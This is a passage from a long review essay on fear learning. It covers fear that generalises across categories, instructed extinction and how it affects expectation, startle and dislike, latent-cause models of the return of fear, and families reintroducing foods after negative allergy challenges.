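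Some researchers exclude the interpretations closest to reclassification, such as deciding that an accident scene is staged. Zehtner and colleagues corrected participants who imagined that they were watching a film clip, because this would not help them in everyday life. For reinterpretation, they asked participants to imagine a happy ending or a situation better than it looked. A happy ending adds a hopeful future, but the person in the picture is still suffering. Participants in the 2023 experiment by Diers and colleagues also had to avoid treating the scene as unreal or giving it a different meaning, so its null result concerns only distancing.

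The descriptions that MacNamara and colleagues played to students are closer to a believed meaning, because the students heard them from the experimenters instead of inventing them. But the students did not report whether they believed the descriptions or still remembered them half an hour later. By contrast, readers of the story about the burglar who was really a rescuer learned the new meaning as a fact.

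Few studies seem to directly compare reinterpretations that people believe with ones they merely adopt, although researchers can measure the difference. Cognitive therapy separates how often a negative thought occurs to someone from how true it seems. *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability* (2026) tests whether a negative thought seems less true to people after they read a reply to it.

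A study using the photograph outside the church could include a similar rating. All participants would first see the photograph as a funeral and rate their feelings. One group would then read the photographer's notes, which identify it as a wedding, while another would only imagine that it was one. Both groups would rate how likely it is that the photograph shows a wedding, and a week later they would see it again with no instruction. If lasting change depends on belief, distress should return in the group that only imagined the wedding and stay low in the group that read the notes. If distress persisted in readers who were certain it was a wedding, that would be much better evidence of a surviving value than any failure of ordinary reappraisal.

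## Fear attached to a whole category, 1994 to 2026

Someone who imagines a wedding instead of a funeral changes the meaning of a single photograph, but many fears cover far more than one thing. The woman in the garden is afraid even of snakes she has never seen, so an animal frightens her as soon as she takes it for a snake. If she fears the slow worm only because she thinks it is a snake, her fear should go when she learns that it is a lizard. If she has also come to fear this particular animal, some of the fear may stay. Since the 1990s, psychologists have shown in several ways that people can learn to fear a category, but they have rarely, if ever, moved a member out of the category afterwards.

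### Why new members matter

In *The transfer of respondent eliciting and extinction functions through stimulus equivalence classes*, Dougher, Augustson and colleagues (1994) taught eight people two artificial categories with four members each. They then paired one member of one category with an electric shock and showed one member of the other category without a shock. Six of the eight people later sweated more when shown the remaining members of the first category than those of the second, although none of these had ever been paired with a shock.

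Dunsmoor, Martin and LaBar (2011), in *Role of conceptual knowledge in learning and retention of conditioned fear*, showed the same thing with familiar categories. They analysed data from 24 people, who saw pictures of 40 animals and 40 tools for six seconds each. For some participants, a shock followed half of the animals and none of the tools, and for the others it was the reverse. Nobody told them about this rule or that each picture would appear only once. For each picture, participants rated how strongly they expected a shock. Within the first 20 pictures, their expectations were higher for the category that came with shocks. They also sweated more at pictures from that category.

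Every picture was new, so if participants had learned only that the cow brought a shock and the dog did not, they would have had no more reason to expect a shock after the next animal than after the next tool. Their reaction to a new animal must have come from something it shared with the earlier animals.

The next day, participants took a surprise memory test. They recognised more pictures from the feared category than from the safe one. Within the feared category, they remembered pictures equally well whether or not a shock had followed them.

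Appearance might explain part of the result, since pictures of tools often contain more straight lines than pictures of animals. Dunsmoor and colleagues tried to prevent this by including mammals, fish, birds and insects, but accepted they could not rule it out completely. They also speculated that people who don't know how two things are connected would not extend a fear from one to the other. The woman who learns that slow worms are lizards loses such a connection after her fear has formed.

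### Categories made in the laboratory

People often see members of a familiar category together, such as a spider and a web, so fear of one could also pass to the other by association, without any thought of the category. To avoid both this problem and the problem of resemblance, Vervoort, Vervliet and colleagues built two categories out of abstract figures in *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction within a Novel Arbitrary Stimulus Category* (2014). They assigned the figures at random, so figures in the same category had no more in common than figures in different categories.

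Each category had four members, A, B, C and D. On each training trial, a student saw A and chose one of three figures below it. The computer marked the choice as correct or wrong, which taught the student that B, C and D each belonged with A. The student then had to match the figures in reverse, and finally match B, C and D with one another, without any feedback. Of 51 psychology students, 35 passed all these stages within the 30 minutes allowed.

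Figure B from one category then appeared ten times, eight of them with a shock. Figure B from the other category appeared ten times without a shock. Next, all eight figures appeared once each, with no shocks. The students rated how likely a shock was, from 0 to 100. They expected a shock more after C and D from the feared category than from the safe one, though training had linked C and D to B only through A. The difference was smaller than for the two B figures.

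*Words putting pain in motion* (Bennett, Meulders and colleagues, 2015) extended this work from pictures to words and movements. Its 80 participants learned categories that each contained a shape, a nonsense word and a joystick movement. The word from one category was then paired with a painful shock for about half of the participants, and with words such as "injury" and "danger" for the rest. Participants later rated the joystick movement from that category as more frightening and unpleasant than the one from the safe category, although neither movement ever led to a shock. The fear spread more strongly after real shocks than after threatening words. Resemblance cannot explain the result, because an arm movement doesn't look like a printed word.

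### Removing the shocks from one member

Vervoort and colleagues also tested whether extinction spreads through a category. Seventeen students saw the feared figure B without a shock 15 more times. The other 18 saw figure C 15 times instead. Both groups also saw the matching figure from the safe category, and then all eight figures once more.

The students who had seen B without shocks expected fewer shocks after B, and no longer expected reliably more after C or D than after the matching safe figures. The students who had seen C without shocks no longer expected a shock after C, but they still expected one after B and, to a lesser extent, after D.

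This pattern makes sense if the students were reasoning from the evidence. Their only reason to expect a shock after C or D was that shocks had followed B, so they lost that reason once B was safe. But learning that C was safe gave them little reason to stop fearing B, because eight shocks had followed B itself and they could treat C as an exception. On this reading, people who fear an item because of what followed it will tend to keep fearing it even after they learn that other members of its category are safe.

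Vervoort and colleagues point out a simpler possible explanation. People learn from the absence of a shock only to the extent that they expected one. The students had expected a shock less from C than from B, so they may have learned less from C, whatever its category.

The skin conductance results were weaker than the ratings, as the table shows.

| Question | Expectation of shock | Skin conductance |
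|---|---|---|
| Was the response larger for the feared category, including B itself? | Yes | Yes (p = 0.01) |
| Was it larger for C and D alone? | Yes | Uncertain (p = 0.06) |
| Did it decline while B appeared without shocks? | Yes | No clear pattern |
| Was the response to B lower after extinction with B than after extinction with C? | Yes | Yes (p = 0.007) |

The students did not even sweat more when they saw the feared A than when they saw the safe one, although training had linked A directly to B. Each figure appeared only once in each test, and single skin conductance responses vary widely, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The results are firm evidence of what the students expected, but much weaker evidence of how their bodies responded.

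Other experiments on extinction within a category have given different results. In their second experiment, Dougher and colleagues paired every member of a category with shock, then showed one member repeatedly without it. People stopped sweating at the other members too. When they paired that member with shock again, the response to the others returned. If shock has followed every member, people have reason to see a rule about the category, and when shock stops following one member, that suggests the rule has ended. Vervoort and colleagues add that sharing an outcome may make the members seem more alike. They also note that Dougher and colleagues judged their results by eye, without statistical tests, so some remaining fear may have gone unnoticed.

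Vervoort and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Roche, Kanter and others that had the opposite result to theirs. Participants could press a key to prevent a shock. Extinction with a related item greatly reduced avoidance of the original signal, but extinction with the original signal did little to reduce avoidance of the related item. However, participants had kept avoiding the original signal throughout its extinction, so there was no reduction that could spread to the related item. Pressing a key takes almost no effort, and people may keep doing it long after they have stopped expecting much danger.

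### Typical and unusual members

A person bitten by an adder might come to fear all snakes, while a person bitten by a very unusual snake might fear only that one. People reason about other properties in this way. If they hear that sparrows have a disease, they tend to conclude that other birds have it too, but they are less likely to do so if they hear the same about penguins. Dunsmoor and Murphy (2014), in *Stimulus Typicality Determines How Broadly Fear Is Generalized*, reported the same pattern for fear, which spread more readily from typical members of a category to unusual ones than the other way round.

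Wong and Beckers (2021), in *Trait anxiety is associated with reduced typicality asymmetry in fear generalization*, explain why this might happen. When shocks follow a bear, a cow and a gorilla, people notice that all three are mammals and connect the shock with mammals, but with a bat, a platypus and a seal they are more likely to learn about each animal separately. If so, typicality would help predict what happens after reclassification, because fear learned from typical members would depend more on the category.

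Later experiments have not supported the effect well. Kesim, Pittig and Wong (2024), in *The effect of typicality training on costly safety behavior generalization*, tested whether it extends to avoidance that costs money. Participants learned that pictures from one category came with a blast of noise as loud as 100 decibels. They then used a slider to choose how much to avoid the noise. Moving the slider to 60 percent cut both the chance of the noise and an imaginary payment of a few cents to 40 percent. Participants gave up more money to avoid new members of the noisy category than new members of the safe one. In the first round of tests, those who had learned from typical members did not avoid more than those who had learned from unusual ones. Over the whole test, those who had learned from unusual members distinguished more between the categories, perhaps because their avoidance faded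 more slowly.

*Bitten by the Dog, Afraid of the Hedgehog* (Zaman, Wester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test, which followed a plan that reviewers approved before the experiment began. Half of the participants received shocks paired with typical birds or mammals, and half with unusual ones. The animals' typicality made no detectable difference to how far the participants' fear spread. Taking into account each participant's own view of what counts as typical did not improve predictions of that spread either.

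| Experiment | People analysed | Did fear spread further from typical members? |
|---|---|---|
| Dunsmoor and Murphy | 37 | Yes in skin conductance, no in expectation of shock |
| Wong and Beckers | 88 | Only in the expectations of people with low anxiety |
| Kesim and colleagues | 108 | Not in avoidance, and over the whole test the reverse |
| Zaman and colleagues | 74 | No, in either expectation or skin conductance |

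The original finding may have been a chance result in a small sample, or it may hold only under conditions nobody has yet identified. Zaman and colleagues' experiment also weakens the wider case a little. Participants expected more shocks from new members of the feared category than from new members of the safe one, but they did not sweat reliably more in response to the feared category when averaged over the test.

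The comparison people make during learning may matter more than typicality. Soeter and Kindt (2015), in *Retrieval cues that trigger reconsolidation of associative fear memory*, gave 30 students shocks with one of two pictures. Half of the students saw two spiders, and the others saw a spider and a snake. The next day, each student read only the word for the animal that had come with shocks, then took propranolol, a drug that may weaken a fear memory if a reminder has just opened it to change. On the third day, startle responses suggested that the drug had weakened the fear in students who had seen a spider and a snake, but not in those who had seen two spiders. The word "spider" seems to have opened the memory to change only in the first of these groups.

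Every student took the drug, so there was no placebo group, and the conclusion depends on a comparison between two groups of 15. Still, the comparison suggests that people who see the same picture and get the same shocks can learn either that spiders are dangerous or that this particular spider is. Hearing that the animal is not a spider would reduce the fear only in the first case.

### The return of a category-wide fear

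A person can also learn from experience that a feared category has become safe. Kroes, Dunsmoor and colleagues (2017) studied this over three days in *A reminder before extinction strengthens episodic memory via reconsolidation*, using pictures of fish and birds that each appeared only once. On the first day, participants received ten shocks with pictures from one category. On the second day, they saw new fish and new birds without shocks until they responded equally to both. They therefore did not need to see the original pictures again to learn that the category was safe. This is useful for therapy because a therapist can seldom recreate the event that caused a fear.

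On the third day, participants received four shocks without pictures, and then saw more new fish and birds. Among the 38 people in the main comparison, skin conductance rose clearly for the category that had once come with shocks and hardly at all for the other, whereas general jumpiness would have raised both. In a further group of 16, who had taken their memory tests a day earlier, the difference between the categories was too small to distinguish from chance. Earlier research suggested that seeing a very typical member of the feared category shortly before extinction could prevent fear from returning. Some participants had been given such a reminder, but it made no difference.

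Participants remembered well which category had come with shocks. On average they estimated 9.6 shocks for that category and 0.4 for the other, when the true figures were 10 and 0. But they were poor at identifying which individual pictures a shock had followed. Kroes and colleagues suggest that this made the fear more likely to return. The participant has never seen that a new fish is safe, so it makes sense to be wary of it, especially if they take the unexpected shocks as a sign that the old danger is back.

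Similarly, if the woman in the garden believes slow worms are venomous, a reliable statement that none is venomous covers all of them, while her experience covers only the few she has handled without harm.

### Moving one member out of the category

These experiments suggest that people who learned to fear an item through its category should stop fearing it when it moves out of that category, because it no longer has the property that made it frightening. If the item itself was paired with shocks, they should still fear it even after it is reclassified. The students who went on fearing B after C had proved safe offer some indirect support for the second prediction.

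None of the experiments above changed an item's category after people had learned to fear it, and there may be no published experiment that does. The closest is probably *Derived generalization of attentional bias for laboratory-induced threat*, in which participants learned to fear a signal before learning which other items belonged with it. That added items to a feared category but removed none. In *Distinct representational properties of cues and contexts shape fear and reversal learning*, some signals that had come with shocks became safe and some safe ones began to come with shocks, but their categories did not change. Wyer's participants reclassified a man they had taken for a skinhead, but she measured their impressions of him, not their fear.

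A suitable experiment could use two invented animal species that look too similar to tell apart, so that participants learn each animal's species only from a caption. Each animal would have its own name. Participants would know from the start that a computer will use the species listed in its records to determine whether to give a shock. Shocks would follow half the appearances of one species and never follow the other. Most animals would appear once, but one from the feared species would appear 12 times, followed by a shock 6 times.

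The experimenter would then announce that the records had listed some animals under the wrong species and were now correct. Without the explanation about the computer, participants might reasonably conclude that the safe species sometimes brings shocks too. The announcement should name the animals without showing their pictures, because seeing the pictures without shocks could weaken the fear by ordinary extinction. This probably happened in the experiment that taught category relations after conditioning, where the feared signal appeared many times during the lessons without its unpleasant outcome. A control group would learn that the records had listed the same animals under the wrong island.

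The researchers would then show each animal again without a shock and compare the two groups' responses to its first reappearance. The table gives the predictions for the group that heard about the species.

| Animal | Shocks it came with | Prediction after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to the safe species, seen 12 times | 6 | Some fear stays |
| Moved to the safe species, seen once | 0 | Fear goes |
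| Kept in the feared species, seen once | 0 | Fear stays |
| Moved to the feared species, seen once | 0 | Fear appears |

The animal with six shocks is the most informative. If participants no longer expect a shock from it but still blink harder when they see it, their fear has outlasted a reclassification they accept. This probably requires repeated pairing with shock. Kroes and colleagues found that people could hardly say which pictures had been paired with a shock when each had appeared only once, so a single pairing may leave little fear attached to the item itself.

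If participants also still feared the animal that was never paired with a shock, direct pairing could not explain that fear. They might remember the animal as threatening because they first saw it under the feared name, much as Wyer's participants seemed to remember a rude man. If the fear disappeared, that would show that the fear had depended on the category, but not whether the category's own value was stored or computed.

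Anxious people may benefit less from such a correction, because an item that moves to a safe category becomes less frightening only if the person treats that category as safe. *Conceptual fear generalization in PTSD* (2020) reports that veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder at first responded too strongly to the safe category as well. Kesim and colleagues found that the more anxious students were, the more they avoided new members of the safe category. Wong and Beckers cite an experiment in which anxious people were no more afraid than others of items that clearly belonged to the feared category, but were more afraid of items that belonged to both categories. A legless lizard could easily seem to belong to both, because it still looks like a snake.

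## One instruction, different answers from different measures, 2010 to 2020

In 2012, Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt told people that a shock they had learned to fear would no longer come. Their experiment, *Instructed extinction differentially affects the emotional and cognitive expression*, measured expectation, sweating and startle in the same people. They no longer expected the shock, but they still blinked harder at the cue for it. This showed that a learned fear can change with belief on one measure and persist on another. The instruction was simpler than reclassifying an animal, but a test of reclassification would look for the same combination.

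### Blinking at a shock that nobody expects

On the first day, participants saw two shapes six times each, for eight seconds each time. One shape came with a shock on four of its six appearances. On the second day, half of the participants were told that this shape would not come with a shock, and then everyone saw each shape 16 times without a shock. Participants kept the shock electrode on throughout, because Sevenster and colleagues planned to give another shock at the end.

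The news immediately removed the difference between the two shapes in people's expectations and skin conductance. The difference in startle lasted slightly longer. People who had heard the news still blinked harder at the old shock signal on the first two trials, but not by the third. In people who had not heard it, the difference lasted about ten trials.

The new shock at the end brought back the startle difference in both groups, who again blinked harder at one shape than at the other. Only the people who had not been given the instruction again rated that shape as more likely to bring a shock.

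### Calm bodies and disliked faces

Expectation and startle do not directly measure whether people like a signal, and ratings collected at the end of an experiment come too late to show what an announcement alone changed. Luck and Lipp (2015), in *A potential pathway to the relapse of fear*, therefore asked participants to rate each picture while it was still on the screen.

The pictures were two faces with neutral expressions. One face came with a shock all eight times it appeared, and the other never did. For one group, the experimenter then removed the electrode and announced that there would be no more shocks. The experimenter told the control group nothing about shocks. The first experiment measured skin conductance and the second measured startle.

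Within two trials of the announcement that the shocks were over, startle no longer differed between the faces, and neither did the later part of the skin conductance response, which depends more on anticipation. Both still differed in the control groups. But participants who heard the announcement kept rating the shock face as less pleasant, and their ratings did not differ from the controls', even on later trials.

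Participants might have kept their ratings low because they thought the researchers wanted them to. To check, Luck and Lipp described the procedure in detail to a separate group and asked them to predict the results. This group predicted the opposite of what happened, expecting participants to dislike the face less while their bodies continued to react to it.

In *To remove or not to remove*, Luck and Lipp (2015) found the same lasting dislike in 78 people, whether or not the electrode stayed on. The result for sweating depends more on method. In their later review, Luck and Lipp report scoring one data set in two ways. They found an effect of the announcement when they scored early and late responses separately, but not when they took the largest response from the whole interval.

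### Where the startle results disagree

Sevenster and colleagues found that startle changed more slowly than belief, while Luck and Lipp found that startle fell at once. Differences in method make the conflict smaller than it looks. Luck and Lipp did not play the startling noise until the second trial after the announcement, so they would have missed a response that lasted only one trial. They had also removed the electrode, which Sevenster and colleagues had left on.

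Wendt, Hufenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training*, compared the two procedures in one experiment with 120 students. A third of the students were told nothing about the shocks, a third were told there would be no more but kept the electrode on, and a third were told the same and had the electrode removed. The table shows the startle results for the two groups that were told there would be no more shocks.

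| Experiment | Electrode after the news | Startle on the first trials |
|---|---|---|
| Sevenster and colleagues | On | Stronger for the shock signal for two trials |
| Luck and Lipp | Off | No difference between signals when first measured, on the second trial |
| Wendt and colleagues | On | Stronger for both signals than in the pauses between them |
| Wendt and colleagues | Off | No reliable differences (p = 0.059) |

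Removing the electrode seems to help a little. Blinks stayed above their final level for five trials in students who heard nothing, three in those who heard the announcement, and two in those who heard it and also had the electrode removed. But a p value of 0.059 is weak evidence that no fear remained on the first trial.

Wendt and colleagues did not fully reproduce the 2012 result either. The students who kept the electrode on initially blinked harder at the safe face too, which suggests general nervousness more than a memory of one particular face. The electrode may also have made some of them doubt the announcement. In the experiment with 78 people, Luck and Lipp found that 7 of the 30 who kept the electrode on disbelieved the announcement, compared with 2 of the 24 who did not keep it on.

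### What remained the next day

Wendt and colleagues also tested whether the announcement had a lasting effect. By the end of the first day, neither startle nor skin conductance differed between the two faces in any group. About 24 hours later, 112 of the students returned and saw the faces again, at first without the electrode.

The students blinked harder at the face previously paired with shock than at the safe one, and what they had heard the day before made no detectable difference. Their skin conductance did not differ between the faces until the experimenters reattached the shock electrode. The students could work out that no shock was possible without the electrode, but only their skin conductance was consistent with this knowledge.

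Reattaching the electrode increased sweating in every group, most in the students who, the day before, had heard the announcement and kept the electrode on. Wendt and colleagues suggest replicating this before concluding that the announcement made extinction less durable. They then gave a shock without warning. Startle increased overall, but not especially for the face previously paired with shock, and the announcement again made no difference. This was a weak test of reinstatement because some fear had already returned before the shock.

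Their results for dislike are less clear than Luck and Lipp's. The announcement had no statistically significant effect on how students rated the faces after extinction. However, among students who had heard nothing, the ratings were about 29 times as likely if the students still disliked the shock face as if they did not, compared with about 3 times in each of the other groups. So the announcement may have reduced the dislike slightly.

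Wendt and colleagues describe two other studies that suggest how information might have a more lasting effect. In one, Javanbakht and colleagues found that safety information improved skin conductance results on the second day only if participants heard it again that day. In the other, people told that a shock had become extremely unlikely later showed less return of fear, but the researchers measured this by asking people what they expected.

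### Signals that exchange roles

If information changes some responses but not others, the brain may process it in more than one place. Atlas, Doll and colleagues tested this in *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* (2016). Participants lay in a scanner and saw two angry male faces, one of which was followed by a mild shock about a third of the time. The faces switched roles every 20 trials, three times in all. One group of 30 knew the chances of a shock from the start and read a notice at each switch. The other 38 participants had to work everything out from the shocks.

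The main analyses used the 20 people in each group who had sweated more at the shock face than at the other face late in the first phase. After each notice, each face appeared at least twice before any shock confirmed the change. In the group that read the notices, skin conductance had reversed by then.

To measure how complete the reversal was, Atlas and colleagues added a term to the learning rule for stored values. In their version, the value of a face is the expected chance of a shock, and each notice changes it as follows:

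new value of face A = ρ × old value of face B + (1 − ρ) × old value of face A

The same rule applies to face B, with the letters exchanged. If ρ is 1, the faces' values swap completely, and if it is 0, the notice has no effect. The best estimate was 0.943 for the group that read the notices and 0 for the other group.

Suppose face A has a value of 0.30 and face B a value of 0.05. With ρ at 0.943, a notice lowers A to 0.06 and raises B to 0.29. People in the other group had an estimated learning rate of 0.042, so the first shock after face B would raise B's value only to 0.09. When Atlas and colleagues fitted the model to each person separately, ρ averaged 0.69 among those who read the notices, which suggests that the reversal was less complete in some people.

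Atlas and colleagues then calculated two sets of expectations for the group that read the notices, one that changed at every notice and one that changed only through shocks. Activity in parts of the striatum, a deep brain region involved in learning from reward and punishment, matched the notice-based expectations better. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, also matched them better when the analysis included all 30 people. Activity in the amygdala matched the shock-based expectations (p = 0.019 among the 20 people in the main analysis).

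A second analysis, which did not depend on the learning model, compared the trials just before each notice with those just after it, before any confirming shock. Responses in the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex reversed. Part of the right amygdala continued to respond more to the old shock face, though the difference was not significant when averaged over the whole amygdala. This continued response was strongest in the people whose sweating changed least with the notices. The reversal in the striatum was larger in people whose dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps keep rules in mind, responded more to the notices.

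Atlas and colleagues suggest that the amygdala may track how reliable recent outcomes have been, which determines how quickly a person should learn from the next one. In their experiment, this reliability rose and fell with the expectation of a shock, so the amygdala result doesn't show that people still feared the old face. People may have to estimate reliability from experience, and their estimate could stay the same after an instruction even if their fear had moved to the other face.

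Words can also affect the amygdala in other circumstances. Atlas and colleagues cite earlier work in which the amygdala became active when people had only been told that a shock might come, and in which damage to the left amygdala weakened the bodily response to such a threat. Their own experiment did not measure startle, so it cannot show whether the amygdala signal is related to the startle blinks that persist after people stop believing a shock will come.

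### Two systems, one set of beliefs, or a record of the past

Sevenster and colleagues think their results fit two learning processes better than one. In this account, people learn what predicts what through one process, which information can change immediately. The other process produces the defensive reaction and needs experience. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the second day of Wendt and colleagues' study, when students blinked harder at one face even though they had every reason to think that no shock could reach them.

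The two-process account doesn't easily explain why information also made startle fall faster on the first day. Researchers also measure the two responses at different times, since sweating begins soon after the signal appears, while the startling noise comes later, closer to the time of a possible shock. Wendt and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ because the danger is nearer when startle is measured, not because the measures reflect different memories. Two processes also can't easily explain why dislike remained in Luck and Lipp's experiments after startle had fallen. Wendt and colleagues therefore consider a third process for liking, but a theory that adds a process for each new measure risks only redescribing the results.

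Another possibility is that all the responses depend on beliefs, but on different ones. After the announcement, a participant believes that the face will bring no more shocks, and still believes, correctly, that it brought eight shocks a few minutes ago. Expectation should depend on the first belief, but the second may be a good reason to dislike the face. If so, the dislike doesn't conflict with the participant's beliefs, and the experimenter has given them no reason to drop it.

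This could explain why information about shocks leaves dislike in place while positive information about the signal itself can change it, as Luck and Lipp reported in a later experiment. But the people who read about the procedure did not expect the dislike to last, so they apparently did not see past shocks as an obvious reason for it. Beliefs explain the startle results less well. Someone who rates both shapes as equally safe may have a small doubt that the scale misses, but to explain the results, this doubt would have to be greater for one shape than the other.

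A third explanation is that liking depends on what a thing has appeared with, not on what people expect to follow it. A face that appeared with shocks becomes unpleasant, much as a song can after playing during a bad week. Hearing that the shocks are over does not change what the face has appeared with, so the dislike should remain. Seeing the face without shocks should not reduce it much either, and people do often still dislike a signal after extinction. In Wendt and colleagues' experiment, the dislike shrank during extinction but did not disappear.

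To separate the last two explanations, an experimenter could change what participants believe about the cause of the past shocks instead of the chance of future ones. Suppose participants learn that the shocks came from a faulty cable and coincided with one face by accident. Their dislike should fall if it depends on a belief that the face was somehow responsible, but stay the same if it depends only on the pairing.

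Even if liking involves no prediction, it may affect later fear. Luck and Lipp cite several studies in which fear returned more strongly after a new shock in people who still disliked the signal after extinction. In another study, reducing the dislike reduced the return of fear, which suggests that dislike contributes to it.

### Inferring a new situation

Fear can also return without a separate emotional system if people keep an old association and infer that it doesn't currently apply. *Context, Learning, and Extinction* (Gershman, Blei and Niv, 2010) models this idea mathematically in animals. It assumes that on each trial a single hidden cause, or situation, produces everything the animal observes: the place, the signal, and the shock or its absence. The animal therefore has to group similar trials and infer which group the present one belongs to.

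The number of situations is not fixed in advance. After t trials, and before the animal takes account of what happens on the next one, the probabilities are:

- an old situation = number of trials already assigned to it / (t + α)
- a new situation = α / (t + α)

The number α sets how readily the animal infers a new situation. Gershman and colleagues set it to 0.1, so after 20 trials in one situation, the probability of a new one starts at 0.1 / 20.1, or about 0.5 percent. A missing shock, particularly in an unfamiliar place, raises this probability because the old situation predicts it poorly. If the shocks stay absent, the animal assigns the safe trials to a new situation and keeps what it learned about the old one.

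The model reproduces renewal. In a simulation with 20 tone-shock pairings in place A and 50 tones without shock in place B, fear fell in B and returned in A. It also returned in an unfamiliar place C, where the evidence didn't clearly favour either situation. Rats younger than about 22 days do not show renewal, and neither do rats with certain kinds of damage to the hippocampus before training, although other kinds of hippocampal damage have left renewal intact. The model reproduces this lack of renewal if α is 0, which prevents the animal from inferring a new situation.

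To apply the model to instructions, one can assume that an announcement directly changes the probabilities of the situations. Suppose that in the old situation the signal brings a shock with probability 0.8, and that in the safe situation a shock is a rare accident with probability 0.02. As before, a shock is worth −10. After the announcement, the participant gives the safe situation a probability of 0.8 and the old one 0.2. The remaining fear is an average over both:

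(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.02) × (−10) = −1.76

Before the announcement it was −8. The participant still has the old association in full, but gives it little weight. Now suppose the signal appears and a shock follows. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the old situation by comparing how well each situation predicted the shock:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.16 / 0.176 = 0.91

With unrounded figures, the fear is then:

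(0.909 × 0.8 + 0.091 × 0.02) × (−10) = −7.29

One shock has restored most of the original fear. Under the simple rule for updating stored values, with a learning rate of 0.2, the same shock would have changed the value only from −1.76 to −3.41. The table also shows what happens if the signal appears without a shock.

| After the announcement | Probability of the old situation | Fear |
|---|---|---|
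| Before the signal appears again | 0.20 | −1.76 |
| The signal appears without a shock | 0.05 | −0.58 |
| The signal appears with a shock | 0.91 | −7.29 |

In reinstatement tests, the new shock usually comes without the signal. The calculation gives the same result if such a shock is 40 times as likely in the old situation as in the safe one, which is the ratio of 0.8 to 0.02.

Gershman and colleagues acknowledged that their model could not explain spontaneous recovery, because it did not represent the passage of time. A later model by Cochran and Cisler does. *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* (Kennedy, Lee and colleagues, 2024) explains that an animal in this later model first assumes that the most recent situation still applies. This assumption weakens with time, until the animal treats all the situations it knows as equally likely.

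In the example, equal probabilities would put the fear at −4.1, however confident the person had been the day before. This may be why the announcement made so little difference to startle after 24 hours in Wendt and colleagues' experiment. But the model calculates a single expectation, so it doesn't explain why the sweating response appeared only after the electrode was back while the startle response appeared before then, unless the two responses depend on that expectation in different ways.

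### When the old association itself changes

If a sudden change leads an animal to infer that it is in a new situation, a gradual change might not, and new learning should then alter the old association. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* reports a test of this idea in which shocks followed a tone less and less often. Fear returned less than it did after ordinary extinction or after extinction in which shocks became more frequent.

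Kennedy and colleagues made the shocks weaker instead of rarer. In six experiments with rats, they first paired a tone with a shock of 0.8 milliamperes, then reduced the shock over three days to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 before stopping it. Across the experiments, the 46 rats that received gradually weaker shocks and the 47 that received ordinary extinction froze about equally often at the tone by the end. Two or three weeks later, the rats that had received gradually weaker shocks froze less. Receiving the same weak shocks in a scrambled order did not protect rats from reinstatement, and switching straight to the weakest shock did not prevent spontaneous recovery.

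The advantage reversed when the gradual reduction took place in a different chamber or began three weeks after the original shocks. Cochran and Cisler's model wrongly predicted that gradual extinction would still work in these cases, because in that model only the signal's outcome can lead the animal to infer a new situation. The results fit the broader idea that any large change can lead to this inference, but each group had about eight rats.

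Other theories explain the return of fear without hidden situations. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) proposes that the surroundings during extinction become safety signals, which keep the original fear from being completely erased. On this account, fear returns in a new place because these signals are absent, and after a delay because learning about safety decays. *Prefrontal-hippocampal interactions supporting the extinction of emotional memories* proposes that people learn to stop retrieving the memory of the shocks, and that a new shock is a strong enough reminder to bring it back. Both theories, like the latent-cause model, assume that much of the old learning survives.

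But the latent-cause approach also describes when an old memory should change. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, a learner updates an old memory when the cause they inferred for it seems to be active again, and forms a new one when no known cause adequately predicts what is happening. Gershman and colleagues add that people can reassign past events to different causes. Someone who finds their house flooded may blame rain, then learn the day was dry and consider whether firefighters sprayed the house.

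Correcting a category may work differently from announcing that shocks have ended. After "There will be no more shocks," the old association is still true of the time before the change, and it makes sense to keep it in case that situation returns. "That was never a snake" corrects a mistake about the past, so there is no earlier situation in which the animal was a snake. If people reassign their memories of the animal to the corrected category, the fear should return less easily.

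The experiments on reversed impressions of strangers offer some indirect support, because the old dislike did not make people react more strongly to later bad news. But these experiments measured liking, and the comparison still needs to be tested with a learned fear.

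## Labels and beliefs given up in real life, 2006 to 2026

Some people arrange their lives around a danger for years before a doctor tells them it has gone or never existed. This happens often in allergy clinics, where researchers can count how many patients keep avoiding the food or drug afterwards. These counts are easy to misread as a measure of fear, because people avoid things for many other reasons.

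### Foods that turned out to be safe

In an oral food challenge, a patient eats increasing amounts of a suspect food under medical supervision. The test is negative if no allergic symptoms follow. Van der Valk, Gerth van Wijk and colleagues in Rotterdam asked the families of 157 children what had happened at home after negative tests for milk, egg, peanut or hazelnut (*Failure of introduction of food allergens after negative oral food challenge tests*, 2015). They received answers about 186 tests. After 104 (56 percent), the child started eating the food and continued. After 30 (16 percent), the child ate only traces of it or processed products containing it. After the other 52 (28 percent), the child never ate the food, or tried it once and stopped.

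Other studies had found similar or higher rates of successful reintroduction. According to van der Valk and colleagues, Eigenmann's group reported in 2006 that 18 of 71 patients (25 percent) had failed to reintroduce a food, and van Erp's group reported that 32 percent of 103 children had failed to reintroduce peanut after negative tests. Two studies that tested mostly or only milk and egg reported success in more than 80 percent of cases. The type of food also made a large difference in Rotterdam.

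| Food | Tests | Started and continued | Traces or processed products only | Did not eat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen's egg | 38 | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| Cow's milk | 41 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Hazelnut | 69 | 48% | 12% | 41% |
| Peanut | 38 | 39% | 21% | 39% |

If people keep old associations in case an old situation returns, they should give up a fear more fully when they learn that the danger was never real than when they learn that it has passed. These figures do not support that idea. The doctors tested milk and egg mainly to find out whether a child had outgrown an allergy, and nuts mainly because a blood or skin test had suggested an allergy that the child might never have had. Yet families reintroduced nuts less often than milk or egg. This comparison is a poor test of the idea, though, because nuts have a frightening reputation and are easy to do without.

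Introduction of the food did not fail more often in children who had been ill after eating it, although a stored value should be strongest in them. It failed after 20 percent of the tests on children with earlier symptoms and 32 percent of the tests on children who had never eaten the food, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A history of anaphylaxis, a severe and sometimes fatal allergic reaction, did not make failure more common either. Children who had never eaten the food could not have learned to avoid it from its effects, so their families' caution must have come from test results, advice or things they had heard.

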